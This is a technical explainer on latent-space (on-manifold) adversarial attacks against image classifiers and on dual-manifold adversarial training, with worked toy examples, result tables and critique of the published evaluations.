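The function $\mathrm{Clip}_\eta$ sets any coordinate outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. Lin and colleagues set the bound $\eta$ to 0.02 and the step size $\alpha$ to 0.005, and used five steps in training and 50 in testing. Five steps move a coordinate by at most 0.025, so the training attack cannot cross the full range, which is 0.04 wide.

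The gradient passes through the classifier and then through the generator. For latent coordinate $j$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\lambda_j}=\sum_i\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial\lambda_j},$$

where $x_i$ is now a pixel value of the generated image. The first factor is the gradient that pixel-space PGD uses. The second measures how much the pixel changes when the latent coordinate changes. A coordinate that affects a large region can add up small effects from thousands of pixels, but the attacker cannot set those pixels independently.

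The toy robin classifier computes the score $0.3x_1-0.2x_2-0.1x_3+32.8$ and answers "robin" if the score is positive. Suppose a generator has two latent coordinates and produces the pixels (100, 180, 253) from the original code. Raising the first coordinate by 0.01 changes the pixels by (−5, −2, −1) levels and lowers the score by 1.0. Raising the second by 0.01 changes them by (1, −1, −2) and raises the score by 0.7. To lower the score, the attack increases the first coordinate and decreases the second. The table starts from zero change instead of a random one.

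| Step | Change to coordinate 1 | Change to coordinate 2 | Pixels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (100, 180, 253) | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.005 | −0.005 | (97, 179.5, 253.5) | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.010 | −0.010 | (94, 179, 254) | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.015 | −0.015 | (91, 178.5, 254.5) | −1.05 |
| 4 | 0.020 | −0.020 | (88, 178, 255) | −1.90 |

The classifier is wrong from the second step on. By the fourth step both coordinates have reached their limits, and clipping would cancel any further movement. The first pixel has changed by 12 levels, three times the limit of 4/255 that Lin and colleagues used for pixel attacks, so pixel-space PGD with that limit could not have produced this image.

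On OM-ImageNet, 50 steps of the latent attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier from 74.72% to 0.26%. In the examples Lin and colleagues published, pixel attacks added fine-grained noise, while latent attacks altered the regions that give the picture its meaning.

### What the latent bound limits

The bound of 0.02 keeps the changed code close to the original code and does not directly limit the pixels. For small changes, the largest possible change to pixel $i$ is approximately

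$$\eta\sum_j\left|\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial w_j}\right| .$$

In the toy example, this is 0.02 × (500 + 100) = 12 levels for the first pixel. The sum depends on the generator and the image, so the same bound can allow a faint change in one image and an obvious change in another.

Latent bounds are also difficult to compare across generators, because rescaling every coordinate could give a step of 0.02 ten times the effect while leaving the set of images the generator can produce unchanged. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) does not clip the latent code, partly because a limit on the code has no principled relation to a limit on pixels.

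The face codes of Abdal and colleagues give a rough sense of scale. On average, they lay 30.67 from the average face code. Each code has 18 × 512 = 9,216 coordinates, so changing every coordinate by 0.02 moves the code by an L2 distance of 1.92, about 6% of the average distance. Lin and colleagues trained a different StyleGAN on different images, so the ratio may not carry over, but it suggests that 0.02 is small compared with the differences between images.

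### Whether the true label survives

It is safe to assume that a small enough change to an image's pixels leaves its true label unchanged. The assumption is less safe for changes in latent space, because they affect the image's content. For example, moving the latent code of a cat far enough toward that of a dog eventually produces an image of a dog, and "dog" is then the correct label.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built this condition into their definition. Let $p(y\mid\tilde x)$ be the probability of label $y$ for the altered image $\tilde x$ under the true distribution of images and labels. Given an image with label $y$, an altered version $\tilde x$ is an on-manifold adversarial example if

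$$f(\tilde x)\ne y\quad\text{and}\quad p(y\mid\tilde x)>p(y'\mid\tilde x)\ \text{ for every } y'\ne y .$$

Under this definition, the classifier is wrong and the original label is still the most probable one. Nobody knows the true distribution of real photographs, so we can't use the definition to check a particular image.

Stutz and colleagues addressed this by training a separate generator for each class. A generator trained only on sixes should produce only sixes, however the attacker changes its code. They used VAE-GANs, which combine a GAN with an encoder that finds the latent code directly. Their codes had ten coordinates, and the attack could change each one by up to 0.3. The changes to the images were often meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten "8" or the collar of a pullover.

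The researchers also built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts. An attack that alters these amounts cannot change which letter the image shows. The learned generators were less reliable and sometimes produced irregular characters, including a misshapen "A".

When Stutz and colleagues used one generator for all classes, they reduced the bound to 0.1 to protect the labels, but some attacked images still crossed into another class. This matters for DMAT because Lin and colleagues used a single StyleGAN for all ten classes. Their codes contain no separate label, so only the small latent bound protects the true label. Lin and colleagues published example images but did not report asking people to label the attacked ones.

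Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, did carry out such a test. Their attack makes a new image from scratch instead of altering an existing one. It uses a generator that takes a class label $y_s$ as well as a random vector $z^0$, and searches for a nearby vector $z$ that minimises

$$A(z)+\lambda_1 B(z)+\lambda_2 C(z).$$

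Here $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The parts of the loss have different purposes:

- $A=-\log f(y_t\mid g(z,y_s))$ falls as the attacked classifier $f$ becomes more confident in a wrong label, $y_t$.
- $B$ averages, over all coordinates, the distance that each one moves beyond a limit of $\epsilon$ from its starting value. Unlike clipping, it allows larger changes at a cost.
- $C=-\log c(y_s\mid g(z,y_s))$ rises if an auxiliary classifier $c$, trained together with the generator, stops recognising the intended class.

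Song and colleagues tested a version of the attack that accepts any wrong label on two handwritten-digit classifiers with certified defences. Each defence comes with a proof that changing pixels by up to 0.1, on a 0-to-1 scale, can fool the classifier on at most 35.0% of images for one defence and 5.8% for the other. For each digit, they generated 1,000 images that the classifier got wrong, and five people labelled each image. The majority label matched the intended digit for 86.6% of the images for one defence and 88.8% for the other. The proofs remain valid because their threat model doesn't include these generated images.

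The same figures show that the attack failed to preserve the label in 11% to 13% of the images. People did not see the intended digit in these images, even though the attack included an auxiliary classifier to prevent this. For the digit "1", they recognised only 48.3% and 57.3%. *AT-GAN* (2019) also notes that an auxiliary classifier cannot guarantee a realistic image, so the method needs human evaluation.

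The generator can be at fault for changing an image's correct label, but a small change in the code might also make it produce an unnatural patch or texture. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Lin and colleagues asked whether the latent attack might mostly exploit such behaviour, which a classifier should not have to withstand. The reviewer also asked whether the generator's low curvature already prevented this, and whether a more robustly trained generator would help. Human labelling would identify images that no longer show the right object, but might miss strange textures that leave the object recognisable.

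The concern is plausible, at least for other generators. Shaar and colleagues found that repeatedly optimising latent codes can build up small local artefacts in the image, so they blur the change to the code every ten steps.

### Attacks through newer generators

Later attacks use larger generators and need less information about the classifier. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) searches the latent space of StyleGAN2 without access to the classifier's gradients. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, report that this method needs fewer than 20,000 queries to produce a chosen wrong label. They criticise its reconstruction errors and its dependence on generators made for one kind of image, such as faces.

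Shaar and colleagues used only the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates many kinds of images from text. Stable Diffusion creates new images by running a diffusion process on the autoencoder's latent codes, but the attack doesn't use that process. The encoder provides a starting code in a single pass, so the attack avoids the slow search that StyleGAN requires.

The attack then changes the latent code for 150 steps to raise the loss of a classifier that the attacker can inspect. It penalizes pixel changes above 16/255 and averages the loss over random resizing and cropping, so that the attack still works after ordinary image processing. The attacker then tries the resulting image on other classifiers.

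With a ResNet-50 as the known classifier, the images fooled four transformer networks 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 72.8% for the best competing attack. Against the other convolutional networks, a competing attack that changes pixels directly did better. The comparison slightly favours the latent attack, because its penalty permits some changes above 16/255, while the strict limit on the competing attacks does not. Shaar and colleagues attribute the gains on transformers to the decoder, which tends to turn latent changes into smooth, broad patterns that affect many kinds of network.

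Khine and colleagues designed an attack for cases in which the attacker sees only the classifier's final label. It makes small random changes to the latent code, records which ones lead to a wrong label, and averages them to estimate a useful direction. The attack uses an ordinary autoencoder and forms the final image as

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+g(z)-g(z_s),$$

where $z_s$ is the code of the original image $x$ and $z$ is the changed code. Fine detail that the autoencoder loses is missing from both generated images, so most of the reconstruction error cancels in the subtraction. The original image supplies the detail. Normalizing flows, which are generators with an exact inverse, avoid the error altogether.

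The decoder generally cannot produce the final image, so the image is not on-manifold in Lin and colleagues' sense. For any one photograph, $z_s$ is fixed, so the attack still searches at most $k$ dimensions after the subtraction. Khine and colleagues argue that the subtraction gives the attack up to $2k$ dimensions, but that bound applies to differences between all pairs of generated images.

The subtraction could also help test DMAT. One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether Lin and colleagues could apply an attack like OM-PGD to natural photographs. They could do this by adding $g(w+\lambda)-g(w)$ to the original photograph, without first replacing it with its reconstruction.

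## Training on latent perturbations, alone and together with pixel perturbations

On-manifold adversarial training (OM-AT) runs the latent attack on each training image and trains the classifier on the result, with the original label. For images $g(w_i)$ with codes $w_i$ and labels $y_i$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty\le\eta}\ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(g(w_i+\lambda)),\,y_i).$$

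DMAT combines the objective for training on latent perturbations with the ordinary adversarial training objective, which uses pixel perturbations. Lin and colleagues combined them because training on either attack alone gave some protection against that attack but left the other highly effective.

### Earlier forms of latent training

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, proposed an early form of latent training. Their attack looks for two latent codes, $z$ and $z'$, that produce similar images but very different classifier outputs. The classifier trains to minimise

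$$c\,\max_{z,z'}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(G(z)),f_\theta(G(z'))\big)+(1-c)\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \|G(z)-G(z')\|_2\le 2\rho+2\epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the size of pixel change the classifier should withstand, $\rho$ is the greatest distance from a real image to the nearest generated one, and $c$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The sum is the ordinary loss on real images. The maximum can be computed without labels because it only measures how much the two outputs differ.

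The triangle inequality limits the distance between the two generated images. A real image lies within $\rho$ of some generated image $G(z)$. After an attacker moves the real image by up to $\epsilon$, it is within $\rho+\epsilon$ of the nearest generated image, $G(z')$. So $G(z)$ and $G(z')$ are at most $\rho+\epsilon+(\rho+\epsilon)=2\rho+2\epsilon$ apart.

Jalal and colleagues expected this search to be easier than a search over pixels, because a code has far fewer coordinates than an image. The search can also find weak points anywhere on the manifold, since neither code has to belong to a training image. But a poor generator requires a large $\rho$, which allows unrealistically strong attacks and could make the classifier less robust on real images.

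They also argued that protecting all such pairs of generated images is enough to protect real images. This argument is sound only if the classifier first replaces each input with a nearby generated image. If it receives real images directly, the triangle inequality limits the distance between the generated images, but not how differently the classifier treats a real image and the generated image nearest to it. For example, if an attacker moves an image perpendicular to the manifold, the nearest generated image may stay the same. Then $z$ and $z'$ coincide and the latent loss is as low as it can be, even though the attack succeeds.

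Jalal and colleagues alternated their latent training with ordinary adversarial training. On MNIST, with L2 changes of up to 1.5, their classifier reached a robust accuracy of 96.26%, against 91.88% for TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises predictions that change under attack. They attacked the original test images, so the gain doesn't depend on replacing images with reconstructions. But the test covered only pixel changes within a norm ball, and the comparison with TRADES doesn't show how much of the gain came from the latent training.

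Stutz and colleagues used essentially the OM-AT objective, with an encoder to supply the codes. They wanted to improve accuracy on new images rather than resist attacks. They reasoned that an on-manifold adversarial example could occur naturally, so misclassifying it is an ordinary error. In their experiments, latent training left robustness to pixel attacks largely unchanged. They also combined latent and pixel training, two years before DMAT, which improved clean accuracy but reduced pixel robustness. They presented the combination as a way to control this trade-off.

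### Results of each kind of training alone

Lin and colleagues compared the methods on OM-ImageNet, the dataset of StyleGAN reconstructions in ten classes. Each classifier was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. They trained one OM-AT network with a single-step latent attack and another with a five-step latent attack, then tested every network with 50-step attacks.

| Training | FGSM | PGD-50 on pixels | OM-PGD-50 on the code |
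|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.59% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel attacks (AT) | 48.02% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Latent attacks, one step | 17.15% | 0.03% | 20.19% |
| Latent attacks, five steps | 21.68% | 0.25% | 27.53% |

OM-AT raised accuracy under the latent attack from almost zero to between 20% and 28%, but gave practically no protection against PGD on pixels. Of the 7,200 test images, 0.25% is 18 images and 0.03% is two. These networks resisted FGSM, a weaker attack, on about a fifth of the images, so testing with FGSM alone would have wrongly suggested that latent training carries over to pixel attacks.

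Pixel training carried over a little better. It raised accuracy under the latent attack to 7.23%, or about 520 images classified correctly, compared with 19 for the ordinarily trained network. That is still far below OM-AT's accuracy.

The OM-AT result is also evidence against the claim that protecting generated images protects the images near them. Every OM-ImageNet image lies exactly in the generator's range, so reconstruction error can't explain the failure. The result doesn't directly test the method of Jalal and colleagues, which searches for pairs instead of changing the codes of training images.

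### Why neither kind of training covers the other attack

The three-pixel robin image from the earlier examples, with pixels (100, 180, 253), can illustrate both failures. Its generator has two latent coordinates. Raising one by 0.01 changes the pixels by (−5, −2, −1) levels, and raising the other by 0.01 changes them by (1, −1, −2).

A classifier with weights of 0.06, −0.22 and 0.14 might give this image a score of 1.5. Changing either latent coordinate doesn't affect the score, because the effects of the three pixel changes cancel out. No latent attack can fool this classifier, so OM-AT would have nothing to correct. But an attacker who changes each pixel by four levels, to (96, 184, 249), lowers the score by 4 × 0.42 = 1.68, to −0.18, and the classifier gets the image wrong.

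The earlier classifier with three weights of 0.1 withstands every attack in the norm ball but is vulnerable to latent perturbations. Raising both latent coordinates by 0.02 gives the pixels (92, 174, 247) and lowers the score from 1.5 to −0.5.

The classifier in this example can resist both attacks. If the weights 0.06, −0.22 and 0.14 were a fifth smaller and the starting score stayed at 1.5, pixel attacks could lower the score by at most 1.34, and latent attacks would still have no effect.

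Latent training can miss far more directions of change in real images. Small changes to an OM-ImageNet code can move the image in at most 7,168 independent directions, or 3.6% of those in pixel space. OM-AT doesn't directly constrain how fast the classifier's output changes along the remaining directions, and pixel-space PGD can use all of them.

Stutz and colleagues found evidence that pixel attacks mostly push images off the image manifold. They attacked images from their dataset of letters, whose manifold they knew exactly, and then projected each adversarial example back onto the manifold. The projection almost always returned the original image, so the attack had moved the image nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

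They explained this by assuming that a well-trained classifier has a low, nearly constant loss on the manifold around each image. If the loss is flat along the manifold, its gradient must point away from the manifold, so gradient attacks push images off it. Latent training flattens the loss further along the manifold, so it does nothing to stop these attacks. The assumption fits OM-ImageNet less well. All the networks there misclassify roughly a fifth or more of the unaltered test images, so their loss is not close to zero everywhere on the manifold.

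Pixel training may fail to defend against latent attacks because these attacks leave the norm ball, or because they follow high-variance patterns, which pixel training barely corrects in the Gaussian model of Xiao and colleagues. The OM-ImageNet results don't show which explanation matters more, because the latent attack has no pixel limit. One could test this by restricting the latent attack to images inside the norm ball and checking whether it still fools the pixel-trained model.

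### The DMAT objective

DMAT trains on the sum of the two worst-case losses:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(g(w_i)+\delta),y_i)+\max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty\le\eta}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(g(w_i+\lambda)),y_i)\Big].$$

Both maximisations start from the same training image but run separately, one changing only the pixels and the other only the latent code. An attacker could combine them and submit $g(w+\lambda)+\delta$, but DMAT never trains on such images and Lin and colleagues didn't test them. In linear examples like the ones above, the damage from the two attacks adds up, so a classifier could withstand each one alone and fail against both together.

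The two losses have equal weight, so the balance between them depends on the bounds $\epsilon$ and $\eta$. In their supplement, Lin and colleagues tried smaller values of each bound but measured only clean accuracy and accuracy under unseen attacks. They left out the attacks used in training because those results depend on the threat model chosen for training. This leaves unclear how much a larger latent bound would reduce robustness to pixel attacks.

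*Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2024) presents a training method that improves robustness by producing a higher proportion of off-manifold examples. It leaves for future work whether controlling the ratio of on-manifold to off-manifold examples could improve accuracy and robustness together.

### One training iteration

The published settings give the following procedure for each batch.

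1. Take 64 images from OM-ImageNet, with their latent codes and labels.
2. Run PGD-5 on the pixels, with a bound of 4/255 and steps of 1/255.
3. Run OM-PGD-5 on the codes, with a bound of 0.02 and steps of 0.005, and generate images from the changed codes.
4. Run the classifier on both sets of attacked images and add the two losses.
5. Update the classifier's parameters by gradient descent. The generator's parameters stay fixed.

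Lin and colleagues trained for 20 epochs (passes through the 69,480 training images), or about 21,700 updates. They used two P6000 graphics processors, a momentum of 0.9, a weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$ and a learning rate that varied on a fixed schedule. The AT and OM-AT networks had the same optimiser settings and attack bounds. The DMAT loss doesn't include unaltered images, although some attacked images differ little from the originals because the attacks start at random points and take a limited number of steps.

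The amount of computation in training depends on the number of passes through each network. The table gives the number of passes for each training image in each epoch. A classifier pass means running one image forward through the classifier and computing gradients backward.

| Training | Classifier passes | Generator, forward | Generator, backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AT | 6 | 0 | 0 |
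| OM-AT, five steps | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| DMAT | 12 | 6 | 5 |

AT needs five passes for the attack and one for the update. DMAT needs ten for its two attacks and two for the update. Each latent step also runs the generator forward and backward, and one more forward pass produces the final image. Over 20 epochs, the generator makes about 8.3 million images. Training StyleGAN and searching for a code for each of the 76,680 training and test photographs require additional computation.

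DMAT thus uses twice as much classifier computation as AT, plus the generator's computation. The published comparison trains both methods for the same number of epochs and doesn't adjust for this difference. Training AT for longer, or with a stronger pixel attack, would show how much of any difference in results comes from the extra computation.

DMAT needs extra computation only during training, since it doesn't project images onto the manifold at test time. This also makes the defence easier to test, because PGD can compute the classifier's gradient directly. Some other defences replace each input with its nearest generated image, which makes the gradient hard for simple attacks to compute but leaves the classifier vulnerable. Jalal and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one such defence, DefenseGAN, to 3%, after an earlier attack had left it at 55%.

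### A version based on TRADES

Lin and colleagues also adapted DMAT to TRADES. Writing $x_i=g(w_i)$ for the unaltered image, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\Big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i),f_\theta(x_i+\delta))+\beta\max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty\le\eta}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i),f_\theta(g(w_i+\lambda)))\Big].$$

Without the latent penalty, this is ordinary TRADES, for which Lin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 6. The loss on the unaltered image rewards correct labels. The two penalties compare the classifier's output before and after each attack, so they reward unchanged outputs, right or wrong.

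This matters most for images the classifier already gets wrong. If it labels an unaltered image of a truck "car", standard DMAT still trains it to label the attacked versions "truck". In the TRADES version, the penalties pull its predictions for the attacked versions towards "car", and only the loss on the unaltered image pushes them towards "truck". A larger $\beta$ gives stable outputs more weight relative to correct ones.

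Adding the latent penalty to TRADES raised accuracy under OM-PGD-50 from 8.92% to 26.82% but lowered accuracy under PGD-50 from 46.06% to 42.57%.

### DMAT against the attacks it trains on

The main comparison is between standard DMAT and AT. The tests include the momentum iterative attack, a variant of PGD that combines the current gradient with those of earlier steps. In the "worst of three" row, an image counts as correct only if the classifier classifies it correctly under all three pixel attacks.

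| Attack | AT | DMAT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 48.02% | 49.12% | +1.10 |
| PGD-50 | 38.88% | 37.86% | −1.02 |
| Momentum iterative attack | 39.21% | 37.65% | −1.56 |
| Worst of three pixel attacks | 38.80% | 36.66% | −2.14 |
| OM-PGD-50 | 7.23% | 20.53% | +13.30 |

DMAT kept most of AT's pixel robustness and nearly tripled AT's accuracy under the latent attack. It was about as accurate under that attack as the single-step OM-AT network, but did not match the more specialised latent training of the five-step OM-AT network, which reached 27.53%.

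DMAT loses more pixel robustness relative to AT than PGD-50 alone measures. Adding FGSM and the momentum attack lowered AT's accuracy by only 0.08 points from its PGD-50 result but lowered DMAT's by 1.20 points, widening the gap between them from about one point to two. PGD-50 therefore missed more of DMAT's weaknesses than of AT's, and further attacks could widen the gap again.

DMAT also classifies more unaltered images correctly than AT does (77.96% versus 73.31%). Under PGD-50, DMAT retains about 49% of its clean accuracy and AT about 53%, so part of DMAT's pixel result comes from its higher clean accuracy rather than greater resistance to attack. Under the latent attack, DMAT retains about 26% of its clean accuracy and AT about 10%.

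An attacker who can choose to perturb either the pixels or the latent code of each image would do at least as well as the stronger of the two attacks alone. Accuracy against such an attacker is therefore at most 20.53% for DMAT, 7.23% for AT and 0.10% for five-step OM-AT. It could be lower, because a model that classifies an image correctly under one attack may misclassify it under the other. By this measure DMAT is the best of the three, but it still misclassifies at least 79% of images.

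### Limits of the evaluation

The three pixel attacks are closely related, since they all follow the gradient of the same loss. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Lin and colleagues asked for a more varied set, including an attack that works without the classifier's gradients. The reviewer still thought it relatively unlikely that another attack would overturn the pixel results, because DMAT is so similar to established methods. The results support this view to some extent, since PGD-50 does more damage than FGSM, as one would expect if the gradients were useful to an attacker.

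The latent result rests on less evidence. It comes from a single attack that used the same generator, bound and step size as the training attack but took more steps. This measures how well DMAT resists a stronger search within the threat model used in training. It doesn't show how the classifier would respond to larger latent changes or to another generator, and a better latent attack might lower the 20.53% accuracy.

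Chance is another source of error. With 7,200 test images, an accuracy near 38% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. If the two networks' errors were independent, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. By that estimate, the one-point gap under PGD-50 could easily be due to chance, the two-point gap in the worst case is less likely to be, and the 13-point gain under the latent attack is far too large to be. Both networks were tested on the same images, so the comparison is probably somewhat more precise than this estimate.

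This calculation accounts only for variation from the choice of test images. Training the same network again with a different random start would also change the results, and Lin and colleagues reported one result for each method, without repeat runs. Another reviewer asked how performance would vary between runs and whether the differences were statistically significant.

In the NeurIPS meta-review, which summarised the case for the paper, the person handling it wrote, "I don't believe the claim that this defense works". They did praise OM-ImageNet as an interesting way to test defences that project images onto a manifold, and they expected future studies of the dataset to be interesting.

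The meta-reviewer cited no failed experiment or successful attack to support their disbelief. Part of the doubt may concern projection, which DMAT doesn't use at test time. The authors' reply to the reviewers had included an extra experiment with projection, and three of the four reviewers objected that the attack in it ignored that step. This is a serious flaw in that experiment, but it doesn't affect the OM-ImageNet results for the unprojected classifier.

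The disbelief is easier to justify if a working defence has to stop most attacks, since DMAT doesn't stop most attacks even of the kinds it trains on. The published figures give good support to the narrower claim that DMAT resists this latent attack much better than AT does while losing little pixel robustness.

### Joint training on other datasets

Xiao and colleagues tested the same idea on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Their method, joint-PGD adversarial training, trains on both pixel and latent attacks. Instead of StyleGAN, they used a conditional variational autoencoder, whose decoder receives the image's label as well as its code. The codes had ten coordinates for MNIST and 128 for CIFAR-10.

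The pixel bound was 0.3 for MNIST, on the 0-to-1 scale, and 8/255 for the other datasets. The corresponding latent bounds were 1.0 and 0.1. The training attacks took 40 steps on MNIST and ten on the others. The table gives accuracy under PGD for each kind of training.

| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary | Pixel | Latent | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixel | 3.92% | 95.51% | 2.11% | 95.70% |
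| MNIST | Latent | 10.74% | 15.53% | 96.78% | 96.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel | 5.39% | 50.18% | 3.21% | 49.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent | 3.41% | 8.51% | 26.66% | 28.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Pixel | 7.31% | 27.27% | 1.21% | 25.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | Latent | 0.34% | 4.18% | 10.75% | 10.12% |

As on OM-ImageNet, training on one attack gave little protection against the other, and joint training came close to the better of the two specialised networks in every row. The largest shortfall was 1.7 points, for pixel attacks on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, joint training did slightly better against latent attacks than latent training alone. The drop from 27.53% to 20.53% on OM-ImageNet may therefore be specific to that dataset or to those training settings.

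The generator makes the latent figures hard to interpret, though. Under a single-step latent attack on MNIST, the latent-trained network reached 99.66% accuracy, higher than its 98.63% on unaltered digits. An attack shouldn't make images easier to classify. The decoder probably does so here because it receives the correct label and produces a more typical example of that digit than the original. The test may therefore give the classifier help it wouldn't have against a real attacker.

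On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues found that their generator modelled the images poorly and blurred them after even a small change to the code, so they kept the latent bound at 0.1. Training on latent attacks therefore includes many blurred images, which are absent from training on pixel attacks alone. Some of the gain from 8.51% to 28.54% could come from learning to recognise blurred images. Testing each network on reconstructions with unchanged codes would show how much.

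The paper also has a set of results labelled "ImageNet", but they repeat the OM-ImageNet figures of Lin and colleagues, so they don't replicate DMAT. One figure appears to have been copied incorrectly. For five-step OM-AT under PGD-50, the table gives the single-step network's accuracy of 0.03% instead of the correct 0.25%.

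## Results against attacks not used in training

DMAT is mainly meant to help a classifier withstand attacks that its developers did not anticipate, so Lin and colleagues also tested their networks on seven attacks not used in training. They took these attacks from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which argues that most defences look stronger than they are because they are tested on the same attack they were trained on.

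### How the attacks work

Each attack alters the image through a set of parameters, which it updates step by step using the classifier's gradient with respect to them.

- Fog overlays a cloud pattern. The diamond-square algorithm draws the pattern by setting the brightness of a few points, then repeatedly filling the gaps with the average of the neighbouring points plus an offset, which shrinks at finer scales. Computer graphics normally uses random offsets, and the attack replaces them with harmful ones.
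- Snow scatters small flakes at random positions and optimises their intensity and direction.
- Gabor covers the image with Gabor noise, which consists of short bursts of stripes, and optimises properties such as their orientation.
- Elastic shifts each pixel slightly and smooths the shifts so that neighbouring pixels move together.
- JPEG works on the image in its compressed form, which describes each small block as a mixture of wave patterns. The attack runs PGD on the strengths of these patterns and converts the result back into pixels.
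- L2 is PGD with a limit on the Euclidean length of the pixel change.
- L1 limits the sum of all pixel changes. At each step it finds the pixels with the largest gradients, pushes them to the end of their range until the budget runs out, and averages the result with the image from earlier steps.

Even a weak elastic attack can move an image outside the L∞ norm ball. If a pixel with value 40 lies next to one with value 200, a shift of half a pixel replaces the 40 with the average of the two, 120. This change of 80 levels is 20 times the limit of 4/255 that Lin and colleagues used in training.

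Random fog and snow were already standard tests. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) applied them to ImageNet photographs, along with 13 other kinds of corruption. Kang and colleagues found that random versions of their own attacks had little effect on classifiers, but optimised versions made them misclassify images with high confidence, even though the optimised snowflakes were fainter than the random ones.

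### How strong the attacks were

The strength of an attack depends on its budget $\epsilon$, whose units differ from attack to attack. To put the attacks on a common scale, Kang and colleagues trained networks on each attack and recorded the best accuracy that any of them reached against it, which they called the adversarial training accuracy (ATA). They then chose six budgets per attack, from barely harmful to very strong, and scored a defence by

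$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)} .$$

A score near 100 means the defence does about as well against attack $A$ as a network trained on it. mUAR is the mean of this score over the L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks.

Lin and colleagues used one budget per attack and 200 optimisation steps. The table compares their budgets with the calibrated ranges. The ATA figures come from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. An ordinarily trained network reaches 86.7% clean accuracy on this subset.

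| Attack | Budget in the DMAT tests | Calibrated range | ATA at the DMAT budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 128 | 128 to 8,192 | 85.8% |
| Snow | 0.062 | 0.0625 to 8 | 84.0% |
| Elastic | 0.5 | 0.25 to 16 | 83.2% |
| Gabor | 12.5 | 6.25 to 1,600 | 79.8% |
| L2 | 1,200 | 150 to 4,800 | 72.6% |

The fog and snow budgets are at the bottom of their ranges, and the elastic and Gabor budgets are one level above the bottom. Only the L2 budget is in the upper half of its range. The JPEG budget of 1,024 doesn't fit the published range of 0.062 to 2, which applies to an L∞ limit on the wave patterns. The code released by Kang, Sun and colleagues, *advex uar*, also offers JPEG attacks with L1 and L2 limits, so Lin and colleagues probably used one of those.

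The L2 budget of 1,200 may be an error. Kang and colleagues set the step size for several attacks to the budget divided by the square root of the number of steps. The elastic and JPEG settings of Lin and colleagues follow this rule exactly, but their L2 step size of 170 corresponds to a budget of 2,400.

Lin and colleagues left out the strongest settings because their attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. Kang and colleagues used targeted attacks, which must produce one randomly chosen wrong label. This is harder, so a targeted attack lowers accuracy less than an untargeted one with the same budget. Because the attacks and datasets differ, DMAT's accuracies are not directly comparable with those in the ATA column.

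Testing an attack at only one strength can be misleading. A network that Kang and colleagues trained on L2 attacks appeared to resist small elastic warps but failed against large ones. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same group, also concluded that tests need a wide range of attack sizes. The DMAT results mostly cover weak versions of these attacks and may not hold for strong ones.

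### Accuracy on OM-ImageNet

DMAT had higher accuracy than AT and OM-AT against every unseen attack. The OM-AT column shows results for the network trained on five-step latent attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary | AT | OM-AT | DMAT | DMAT minus AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.03% | 19.76% | 22.39% | 31.78% | +12.02 |
| L2 | 1.70% | 41.98% | 5.92% | 51.36% | +9.38 |
| L1 | 0.00% | 21.21% | 14.67% | 29.68% | +8.47 |
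| Elastic | 1.20% | 50.32% | 48.74% | 56.09% | +5.77 |
| Snow | 0.06% | 46.39% | 28.38% | 51.19% | +4.80 |
| JPEG | 0.00% | 10.23% | 0.49% | 14.31% | +4.08 |
| Gabor | 0.03% | 50.43% | 5.19% | 51.61% | +1.18 |

Pixel training alone (AT) provides most of DMAT's resistance to snow, Gabor, JPEG and L2 attacks. Latent training alone did slightly better than AT against fog and almost as well against elastic warping.

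The L1 row is doubtful. Lin and colleagues don't list a budget for L1, and they give identical L1 accuracies on OM-ImageNet and the original photographs for every network trained on attacks. Two different test sets are very unlikely to give the same results to two decimal places, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other.

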